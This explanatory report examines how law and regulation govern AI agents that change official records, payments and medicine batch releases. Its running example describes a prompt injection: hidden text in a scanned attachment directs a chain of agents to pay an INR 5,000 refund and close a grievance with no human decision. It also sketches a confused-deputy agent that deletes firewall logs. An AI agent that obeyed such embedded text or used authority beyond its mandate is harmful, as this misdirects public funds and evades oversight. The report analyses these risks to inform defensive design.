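# Governance of AI agents that act on public digital infrastructure and in regulated workflows

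## What it means for an AI agent to change an official record

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps through software tools, without a person directing each step. An agent told to deal with a complaint about a land fee might open the file, look up the parcel, compare the fee with the tariff, write a reply and enter a correction, deciding the order as it goes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which interact only with their users, because agents interact directly with services such as flight-booking sites. It also distinguishes them from conventional programs, which need the task spelled out in full, because agents can adapt to instructions that leave out a good deal.

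Governments and regulated firms have let software change their records for decades. Payroll runs and direct debits, for example, go through every month without anyone watching each one. But a programmer decided in advance what those programs would do with each kind of input, whereas an AI agent both chooses the change and makes it. It may do so in a system of record, the database an institution treats as the authoritative source on a matter. People can rely on an entry in such a database to sell a house, draw a pension or cross a border.

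### Reading, drafting and changing state

A state change, which technical papers often call a mutation, is any action that alters a record, a payment, a permission or a running system. An agent that looks up a land record is only reading, and one that writes a reply for an official to use or discard is only drafting. Reading and drafting carry their own risks, since an agent can leak a medical file it was only allowed to consult, but a wrong draft alters nothing until an official uses it.

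Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between information, decisions and actions within an agent. The text that a language model produces is only information. It becomes a decision when the planning part of the agent adopts it as the next step, and an action when the agent calls a tool with credentials that can change something outside the agent. If software passes the model's text straight to a tool as a command, all three happen at once, and nobody can object before, for example, a payment is made. Much the same happens when one agent's "draft" is the next agent's instruction.

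An official can undo some state changes in seconds, such as a misspelt name, but Darapaneni and colleagues count payments, served notices and deleted records as irreversible. They judge reversibility by effects in the world, whatever the database allows. For example, the recipient of a recalled e-mail has still read it. By that standard, even a correctable entry may have had effects that can't be undone. If a register wrongly shows a property as free of debt for one afternoon, a bank may lend against it that afternoon. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also considers reversibility in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*, the risk of an agent's actions depends on the range of actions it can perform, whether they are reversible and how much autonomy it has.

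How far an error spreads depends on what else relies on the record. Digital public infrastructure is the set of shared, state-backed systems for identity, payments, data exchange and registers on which many services run. India Stack, a well-known example, combines the Aadhaar identity system, a payments network and tools for sharing documents, and ministries, banks and private firms build their own services on it. A wrong entry in such an identity system can affect both a pension office and a bank that had no part in making the error.

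A regulated workflow is a sequence of business steps in which the law or a supervisor determines how the work is done and recorded. *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (2025) describes a simple case, the tax refund, in which the taxpayer files a return with income statements and receipts. If the return is valid, the tax authority assesses eligibility from income, deductions, credits, tax already paid and residency, then calculates the amount, issues the refund and notifies the taxpayer. An agent could do much of this work by only reading and drafting. It could find the receipts and propose a figure, leaving an official to release the money. The authority can correct a mistake by recalculating the refund before the money is released, but afterwards it has to recover the money from someone who may have spent it.

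### Whose agent it is

Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, distinguish agents that a government deploys from agents that other people deploy "onto" it. In the first case, the government procures and hosts the agent, controls the flow of data and is accountable. They mention Ukraine's Diia.AI, Abu Dhabi's TAMM and Estonia's Bürokratt as programmes of this kind. The government can write its requirements into a contract and test the system before anyone relies on it.

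When a citizen asks a commercial AI assistant to fill in a form or lodge an appeal, the office that receives it did not choose the model, cannot see the citizen's instructions and cannot audit the agent's reasoning. Parazzoli and Monge point out that the office cannot even tell whether the citizen meant to submit what the agent submitted. The office also bears the cost of traffic it never planned for, since agents can file applications and appeals at machine speed. Many public services are still hard for these agents to use. Parazzoli and Monge cite RADAR, a World Bank-led benchmark of 166 countries, which found that in every country AI systems described services better than agents could operate them.

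The same is true of banks and their customers. A bank has far more control over its own agent than over a customer's, but a single transaction may involve both, with the customer's agent writing the request and the bank's agent processing it. The bank's agent then reads whatever the customer's agent put in the request.

### The ordinary controls and the caller they assume

Institutions have long had ways to prevent unauthorized changes to records. Each user or program has an account with permissions, which might let one clerk view land files and another amend them. Programs that run unattended often hold standing permissions, which remain active whatever the task. Under the principle of least privilege, administrators give an account only the rights its work requires. Separation of duties splits a risky operation between people, so that whoever adds a supplier to the books cannot also release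 a payment to it. Approval rules require a named person to consent before an account can perform an action, and an audit log records which account did what, and when.

From all of this, an institution learns a lot about the caller but little about the request. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) traces this gap to application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send commands to one another. An ordinary API checks that a command is well formed and that the sender has permission, but relies on the sender to judge whether the command makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, a scheduling agent working from old data marks a service as offline while a human operator marks it as online. The API accepts both entries, and the record flips back and forth. In another, an agent deletes an "unused" database that other systems still depend on. Every command in these examples is well formed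 and comes from an authorized account.

He and Yu, who are arguing for their own protocol, overstate the case when they write that such interfaces assume a correct caller. Callers have always made mistakes such as mistyping account numbers, and databases have long rejected impossible dates and negative ages. But the ordinary controls could rely on the caller being a clerk who knows the file, recognizes an odd instruction, works slowly enough for a colleague to notice a problem, and has a job to lose. The permission table does not record these safeguards, so it stays the same when an agent takes over the account. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom make a milder version of the point in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), where they observe that governance mechanisms made for human actors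 do not always carry over to autonomous agents.

An organisation could give an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider could then ask the agent to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent would delete the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the insider's do not. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

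Agents can also weaken separation of duties and audit logs. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a procurement agent has wide access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the workflow inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every entry carries the name of a trusted agent. A third scenario involves no attacker. Several agents approve payments or update records together, an error occurs, and the partial logs each agent leaves do not show which component or design choice caused it. These scenarios are invented, so they show how controls could fail, but not how often they do.

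How much approval adds depends on what the approver sees, even though having a person involved makes it look like the strongest of the controls. An approver who reads only the agent's summary of a file has approved the summary without checking the file itself.

### Authority, facts and responsibility

An institution therefore has to ask three separate questions about any change to an official record: was the action authorised, do the facts support it, and who is accountable if it was wrong?

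A valid login establishes only a small part of an AI agent's authority to change a record. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) divides the question of authority into which agent is acting, on whose behalf, who authorised it, what exactly they authorised, for how long and under what conditions. An account with standing permission to amend land records may identify only the agent.

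An agent can easily end up acting on an approval after the facts that supported it have changed, a problem called stale authorisation. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) opens with an agent helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready, but Oma then edits a required field. The check in the agent's working notes is still correct for the old draft, but it does not support submitting the new one. If Oma had agreed to the submission because of that check, submitting now would be stale authorisation. The agencies describe the same weakness in access control, where a system looks up an agent's entitlements once at start-up and keeps relying on the old result.

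An AI agent cannot answer for changing a record because it is not a legal entity. Chan and colleagues argue that institutions will need ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a number plate ties a car to its driver. The employee who used the agent, the managers who reviewed its work and the firm that employs them might each bear part of the responsibility. A public office needs an accountable official, a named person who must answer for an action taken in the institution's name. Komaitis and Chowdhury leave the responsibility with the people and organisations that choose an agent's goals, decide what it may access and deploy it. They also recognise that when an action passes through a chain of agents, platforms and tools, an investigator may be able to attribute it technically and still find nobody who is accountable in practice.

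### An agent's reasons and the evidence for them

When asked why it closed a file, an agent built on a language model will give a clear explanation, often citing the relevant rule. This is a natural-language justification, an agent's written account of why an action is right, given before or after it acts. Evidence means records or measurements that bear on whether an action is correct and that someone can check without relying on the agent's word.

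An agent's justification for an action may be true, but reading it is not enough to find out. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) note that explanations can be persuasive yet unverifiable, and give the example of an agent that wants to shut down a cloud server because the server "appears unused". Traffic figures, a list of the systems that depend on the server and the name of its owner would be evidence. The agent's statement is a claim about what such records would show, and it reads the same whether or not the agent consulted them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, as a reason for caution, that developers train these models by rewarding output that resembles material people rated highly, which is different from teaching a model to recognise the limits of what it knows. When an agent's information runs out, it may fill the gap with something plausible.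 If its information is wrong, it will base its explanation on that same information.

It is easy to read more into a record than it contains. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) considers a company whose rules may require human approval before an agent acts. From the logged approval, it deliberately claims only that there is evidence of a recorded approval. Separate evidence is needed to show that the approver had read the file or made the right decision.

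### The INR 5,000 refund

Darapaneni and colleagues use an invented but ordinary running example that involves all of these difficulties. A state revenue department in India handles citizens' grievances with three agents working under a tahsildar, the local revenue officer. The intake agent reads each grievance and its attachments and classifies it. The department agent looks up the land record and the history of the file and drafts a response. The action agent updates the status of the record, sends the notice and, where the rules allow, refunds fees of up to INR 5,000.

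One grievance arrives with a scanned attachment containing text that a language model can read but a person looking at the image cannot see. The text includes a statement that the matter has been settled in the citizen's favour and an instruction to refund INR 5,000 and close the file.

The intake agent summarises the attachment faithfully, including the hidden text. The department agent treats the summary as one more paper in the file, so it drafts a reply closing the case and passes the refund to the action agent, which can pay it. "Nothing in the chain is a bug," the authors write. Yet the hidden text has become an instruction and picked up the apparent authority of each agent it passed through, and a refund is about to be paid without a human decision.

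On paper the department has separated its duties, with one agent reading, another drafting and a third paying. But each agent accepts the previous one's text without checking it, so the separation provides no independent review. The refund request is well formed, falls within the limit and comes from another agent in the workflow. No officer asked for it, and the tahsildar in whose office this happened never saw it. Its only basis is a sentence in a document supplied by an interested party. If the tahsildar asked why the file was closed, any of the agents could truthfully reply that the file recorded a settlement. Darapaneni and colleagues then suppose that the payment goes to someone with no right to it and that the department has closed a grievance that should have stayed open. They ask who is accountable for that outcome.

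## What the law and official guidance ask of public bodies

A court may have to settle whether the revenue department decided to pay the INR 5,000 refund before anyone can be held accountable for it. A public body has only the powers that the law gives it. Statutes usually give a power to an office-holder, such as a commissioner of taxation, who may delegate it to particular officials. An AI agent holds no office, so its output becomes the department's decision only if a statute treats it as one or an official who holds the power adopts the output.

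### Whether software can make a lawful decision

Some statutes let agencies use computer programs to make decisions. Under section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, such decisions count as the agency's own. German law is more restrictive. Under section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or judgement. If a provision permitted it, an authority could use software to refund a fee that a tariff fixes exactly, but not to decide whether waiving the fee would be fair.

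In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether the tax office had used a discretionary power by sending an automated letter. Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to cancel. After speaking to both men, an authorised officer keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter. It said the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest. The officer had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest came to be there. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already used its power in 2014 and could not use it again.

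All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt. But two of them held that the office had made no decision about the interest, because no official with the power to cancel it had reached a conclusion on the request. They said a decision generally involves both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) reports that the trial judge had also looked for deliberation by an authorised officer and found no sign of it. Celantano had the legal power to cancel the full amount, but he mistakenly believed that anything above A$75,000 needed a senior colleague's approval. His mistake helped to show that he had not made a decision.

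Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve human thought but warned that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown a letter simply by showing that its officer had meant something else. The majority thought such cases would seldom arise, but Kerr doubted this because human and automated decisions now depend so much on each other. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw insufficient prospects of success (Campbell, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, 2018).

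Celantano had at least concluded that Pintarich should have time to pay his tax while the office considered the interest. When an AI agent closes a grievance and sends the notice, there may be no human conclusion behind it. On the majority's reasoning, the department could then be free to disown the notice, even if the citizen had relied on it or a bank had lent money because of it. Kerr's approach would protect the citizen and the bank, but it could commit the department to something that none of its officials had considered. A department can avoid both results if an authorised official reaches the conclusion before the agent acts, or if the legislature has provided for automated decisions.

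*Pintarich* also shows that an access check does not establish whether a legally effective decision was made. Celantano had both access to the letter system and the legal power to cancel the debt, but the court still found that no decision had been made. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the broader argument that current technical protocols can establish that a system authorised an agent to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose their own architecture to fill this gap, so they have an interest in the gap being large.

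### Evidence and reasons

An official with the power to decide must still have a factual basis for the decision and must usually explain it. Courts enforce these two duties separately.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that under this standard an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The agency in that case had expected drivers to detach automatic seatbelts, so it withdrew a rule requiring new cars to have either those belts or airbags. The Court rejected the withdrawal, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

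When a statute requires an agency to decide on the record of a hearing, courts also ask whether its findings are supported by substantial evidence, meaning relevant evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. This is not a demanding test. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert witness told a disability hearing how many jobs a former construction worker could still do, but refused to hand over the private surveys behind some of her figures. The Supreme Court held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony as substantial evidence. Evidence can therefore meet the test even if nobody can check it independently. However, the expert was a qualified person testifying at a hearing, where the claimant's lawyer could question her and the judge could assess her credibility, and an AI agent's written justification has none of these safeguards.

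Under the duty to give reasons, a court judges an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and the agency's lawyers cannot supply better ones later. This rule is named after two Supreme Court decisions in a dispute between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the managers of a utility company, including members of the Chenery family. The Commission had relied on principles from earlier court decisions to prevent the managers from benefiting from shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. In 1943 the Court found that those decisions did not support the order and sent the case back, even though the Commission might have had better grounds. The Commission made the same order again, this time for reasons drawn from its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes the rule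 as a duty to give true reasons rather than plausible justifications made up afterwards.

A public body's decision can fail in court if its stated reason is false, even when the evidence could support the decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. It found that the evidence before the Secretary of Commerce could support his choice. But he had said he wanted the question to help enforce voting rights, and the record showed that this reason was contrived, so the Court sent the matter back.

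The opposite failure is more likely with AI agents. The revenue department could send the citizen a well-written letter that truthfully says it closed the grievance because the file recorded a settlement. But the only mention of a settlement is a sentence hidden in the citizen's own attachment, which is not evidence of a settlement however well the letter explains the decision.

European Union law makes the same separation. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out a right to good administration, which requires EU institutions and bodies to give reasons for their decisions. National authorities owe similar duties under their own law and, when they apply EU law, under its general principles. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice treated the duty to state reasons as a procedural requirement, distinct from whether the reasons are correct, so a decision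 can fail on either ground.

The Court applied the duty to examine facts carefully in *Technische Universität München* (1991). On the advice of a group of experts, the European Commission had refused to exempt an electron microscope from import duty. It always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information. The Court found that the group lacked the scientific knowledge to judge the microscope, so the Commission had failed to examine the case carefully and impartially. It also found that the Commission had not given adequate reasons. An official who adopts an agent's summary of a file with no other source of information is in much the same position as the Commission was.

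The duty to give reasons has indirectly encouraged officials to look at the evidence, because an official who has to write an explanation will normally need to open the file. An agent built on a language model can write an explanation without looking at the evidence. If it does so before acting, the department can show that the reason was not invented later for a court, but the timing alone does not prove that it was the real reason.

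Caputo suggests that people could one day learn more about why an AI system acted than they can about why a human agency did, by monitoring the system's intermediate reasoning or inspecting its internal workings. That would help agencies meet the *Chenery* requirement to give their true reasons, but not the duty to have evidence, because an agent can truthfully report that it relied on a false document.

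A court also needs a record to review. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on work by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who found agencies using automated tools that gave no comprehensible explanation and left too thin a record for a court to examine. Abiri suggests short, plain-language letters giving reasons, and a predictable way to have a decision looked at again. His concern is whether the public accepts a decision as legitimate, and people might accept a decision because of the letter even if the decision is wrong. For a court to test the facts, the department would have to keep the documents the agent consulted as well as its letter.

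### Rules made for automated decisions

Legislators have added rules specifically for automated decisions. Most regulate the system or protect the person affected, and few concern the facts behind an individual action.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public body would normally need the last of these. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

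The Court of Justice extended the article's reach in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA denied making a decision. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation could count as the decision in an office where officials almost always follow it, although the case concerned a score passed between two companies.

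In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company might, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved.

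The GDPR binds both public bodies and companies. Article 22 determines whether they may leave a decision to software and, under some of the exceptions, gives the person a right to human intervention and to contest the result. It does not list the evidence a decision needs. The regulation's accuracy principle is closer to such a requirement because it obliges organisations to keep personal data accurate, but an agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate data.

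The EU's AI Act is also binding, and it places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that decides welfare claims would count as high-risk, but one that corrects land records or refunds fees might well not, even if its mistakes could do serious damage.

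High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. A public body that uses one must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, follow the provider's instructions, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people need to be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an EU amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

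The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The public body must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Little of this requires a check on the facts before each action. Logs help an investigator afterwards, and an overseer who can stop a system need not approve everything it does. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require similar confirmation before an authority stops someone's benefits.

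From 10 December 2026, a new binding duty in Australia requires federal agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies where a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. It therefore covers agents that only prepare a decision for an official. The organisation has to list the kinds of information and decisions involved, but someone in Pintarich's position could not learn from this general description what happened in their own case. The duty also doesn't require evidence before an action or a log after it.

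In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget replaced its earlier memorandum on federal AI use, M-24-10, with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum directs federal agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They may waive these practices in some cases. Testing before use produces evidence about how a system performs in general. A refund agent that is right in 99 cases out of 100 could pass its tests and still have no evidence that the particular payment it is about to make is correct.

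### Guidance written for agents

Official guidance on AI agents is newer and mostly voluntary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has set up a working group of government officials to study how governments should govern with these systems. The group's post *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, says that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep the systems safe and trustworthy. The post gives the officials' own views, not those of the OECD or its member countries, so it imposes no duty on any government.

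The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, has published more practical advice for state and local agencies. Its *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) is based on four principles: a clear purpose with measures of success, oversight and ownership, the reduction of known risks, and an accessible audit trail. The playbook calls its recommendations "goals to strive for" and says builders who cannot meet them all should document the gaps and plan to close them. This is sensible for a small team building a tool to help people apply for benefits, but it would be a weak basis for letting an agent issue the benefits, because the team could document a missing safeguard and go ahead. The audit trail would help an agency reconstruct how a wrong payment was made.

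Singapore's framework for agentic AI is also voluntary, but it advises organisations to set checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's action before it happens, especially if the action is irreversible. A named person would then have to approve a payment before the agent made it, though not necessarily on the basis of any evidence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on identity. In a February 2026 concept paper, its cybersecurity centre proposed a project to show how existing standards could identify agents, control what they may do and link their actions to the people they act for. The paper invites comments on the proposed demonstration and is not binding. It covers both authorising actions beforehand and logging them afterwards, but a system can do both well without checking whether the facts in a request are true.

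### Estonia's agent codes

Estonia has gone further than most countries by trying to put agent identity into law. In June 2026 the Estonian Government announced that it would let people, companies and organisations give agents limited powers (*Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). A user might limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or drawing up a payment, or might cap its spending. The aim was that users would not have to give an assistant all of their rights and data.

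*Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, an ERR News article, reports that one foreign holder of an Estonian digital identity already uses the AI system Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts. He only occasionally enters codes in Smart-ID, the app he uses to confirm his identity. A tax office that receives a form has no simple way to know whether he or the software filled it in.

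By late October the plan was narrower. Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, said agents would not get their own identities. Instead, a person would register an extra code for use when an agent acts on their behalf, and a central database would show which agent was acting for whom. Registration would be voluntary and at first open only to private individuals, with one agent each.

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent the ministry 11 pages of objections and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registering an agent achieves nothing unless the agent also has a strong means of authentication or signing. If that means were weaker than an Estonian identity card, and people gave the agent all their authorisations, the country's overall security would fall. Vahtras replied that the law had to come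 first to avoid delaying the technology later. If engineers found the scheme too complicated or expensive, she said, nothing would happen and the cost to the state would be minimal. Her reply addresses the risk of wasted effort, but not Ansper's main worry, which was that the scheme would go ahead with weak authentication.

No ministry had approved Estonia's bill to create a code for AI agents by the deadline, but the cabinet approved it on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). According to the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, the bill is meant to distinguish a person's own actions from an agent's, and to keep an agent's actions safe, controllable and tied to a particular person (*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called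 it a publicity stunt. Parliament must still pass the bill for it to become law, and even then registration would be optional.

The Estonian Information System Authority is studying the same problem from the side of the office that receives the request, in a €1 million project called *Reason Reserve / Aruait* that runs until April 2028. The authority treats retrieving information, performing an action and obtaining an approval or signature as separate matters. Permission to look up a citizen's records should not also allow an agent to change them, and permission to submit an application does not settle whether the citizen must sign it personally. The authority also wants people to be able to withdraw a permission and block any further action under it. The project will test these ideas on one complete service, including where a person has to step in.

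This would let a public office check an agent's authority before accepting its request, which a log cannot do. An agent with a valid code and the right permission could still submit the wrong income figure, and the tax office would have to catch the error from its own records.

The bill is also unclear about who is responsible for such an error. Ats Albre, president of Estonia's information technology association, gave ERR News the example of a business owner who asks an agent to send data to the national statistics office. Albre wants the law to ensure that the owner remains responsible. That would settle who is responsible for agents that citizens and companies send to the government. The codes would not cover agents that a public office runs for itself, such as those in the revenue department. Responsibility for a wrong refund there is a matter of ordinary public law.

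## What regulators ask of banks, medicine makers and health providers

Sector regulators often specify in more detail than general public law what someone must check before changing a record. A medicine maker, for example, cannot release a batch of tablets until it has test results for that batch. A bank must confirm that its customer agreed to a payment, but it usually need not check whether the customer owed the money. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, and they limit how much of the work an agent can take over.

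### A payment

When a business owner in Spain sends €900 to a supplier, EU law requires her bank to authenticate her with two independent factors, such as a phone she holds and her fingerprint. Some payments, such as very small ones, are exempt. For an online payment, the bank must tie her approval to the amount and the payee, so that nobody can use it to send €9,000 to someone else. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the name she enters with the name on the receiving account and warn her of a mismatch before she approves the transfer, though she may ignore the warning. The bank keeps a record of the transaction, usually for at least five years.

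The name check is independent evidence because it comes from the receiving bank, not from the person who wants to pay. But it covers only the name, and neither bank checks whether the supplier delivered anything.

An AI agent could read the invoice, compare it with the order and fill in the transfer, leaving the owner to approve it. If she gives the agent her codes to approve payments too, the bank, like the Estonian tax office, cannot tell her from the software. Under EU law, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it.

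Payment companies are trying to close this gap with signed mandates. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, with support from more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. A mandate is a digital document stating what the customer wants an agent to buy, which the customer signs with a cryptographic key. In the first version of the protocol, the seller signed the final basket to commit to the items and the price, and a customer who was present at the purchase then signed it too. A customer who wanted the agent to buy something later, without her, signed a statement of intent in advance, which could set limits such as the product, the sellers, the price and an expiry time.

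A valid signature proves that someone used the customer's key to sign that exact text and that nobody has altered it since. This would help settle a dispute about what the customer agreed to, but it does not prove that she was holding the phone or that she understood what she signed. The statement of intent also included the agent's own description of her request, which she was supposed to confirm. If the agent misunderstood her and she confirmed the description without reading it closely, she would have signed the agent's mistake.

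A mandate also does not establish any facts about the purchase. The seller may be dishonest, or the customer may have bought the item elsewhere since signing, which would make the authorisation out of date. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton describes a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. A seller that required a signed basket would have rejected the order. But if the journalist had signed in advance for a dozen eggs at up to $35, he would have authorised the whole purchase, including the $3 priority fee and the $3 tip.

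Denton works on payments at the Bank of England but was writing in his own name. He suggests that authorities could require people to register the wallets their agents control, cap what those wallets can spend, and cut off an agent's access in an emergency. These measures would limit the damage from a bad payment.

Santander and Mastercard have completed a live payment that Electronic Payments International describes as the first in Europe carried out end to end by an AI agent. Hanah-Marie Darley, co-founder of Geordie AI, argues in the same publication that an agent needs guidance on when a payment is appropriate, as well as a valid credential. She expects companies to provide this typically through system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, or design guardrails. A system prompt may well improve an agent's behavior, but a bank could not treat it as an independent check,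 because the agent itself has to interpret the instructions.

A bank may also run its own agent, perhaps to investigate payments it has held on suspicion of fraud and release the harmless ones. In April 2026 the three main US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty model. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announcing the change, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that simply applies fixed rules, so it covers neither an agent that proposes to release a payment nor a rule-based program that checks the proposal.

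The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general expectations about risk management still apply, and KPMG (2026) notes that supervisors can still step in when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies have promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Until the agencies go further, American Banker observed, bankers have to resolve many of the questions themselves.

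The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has had principles on model risk in force since May 2024, and they cover AI models. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and the regulator expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk as a whole. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan to write rules specifically for AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, by contrast, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly mention AI agents. Under these guidelines, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do, and set their controls and human oversight accordingly.

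Like most of the rules for public bodies, these texts concern how an institution manages its systems rather than the facts behind a single action.

### The release of a medicine batch

A finished batch of tablets stays in quarantine until someone changes its status to "released". Before that, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the manufacturer to test samples from the batch. The company's quality unit, the staff who approve or reject products, must also review the production records. The unit remains responsible for release even when a contractor makes the medicine, as the FDA (2025) reminded a skin-care company. In the EU, a Qualified Person, a named professional with legally required training, must certify each batch before it goes on sale. Manufacturers must keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, and often longer in the EU.

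A US regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, sets out when electronic records and signatures can replace paper ones. The system must keep a time-stamped audit trail of who created, changed or deleted an entry, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual and show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Under Annex 11, the EU's guideline on computerised systems, the system should let only a Qualified Person certify a batch for release and should record who did it.

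An AI agent could collect the laboratory results, look for missing entries and prepare the file, but it could not sign the release. The Qualified Person must do that, and cannot rely on experience in place of the test results.

The FDA does not let a manufacturer rely on an outsider's word alone. Ingredient suppliers usually send a certificate of analysis, a kind of attestation (a signed statement by a named source that a particular fact holds). In an April 2026 warning letter to a small Michigan company, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA objected that the company had relied on these certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. The company had also released products without testing them for harmful microbes.

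Purolea's owner used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, and the FDA found that the company had not reviewed them properly. Inspectors told her that she had not carried out process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. She said she had not known this was required because the AI agent had never told her. The FDA replied that, if she resumes production, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces for this kind of work.

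The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, so the case shows little about AI use by careful manufacturers. The law firm Morgan Lewis still considers it significant because earlier warning letters about AI dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device, while this one dealt with a manufacturer's use of AI (*FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, 2026).

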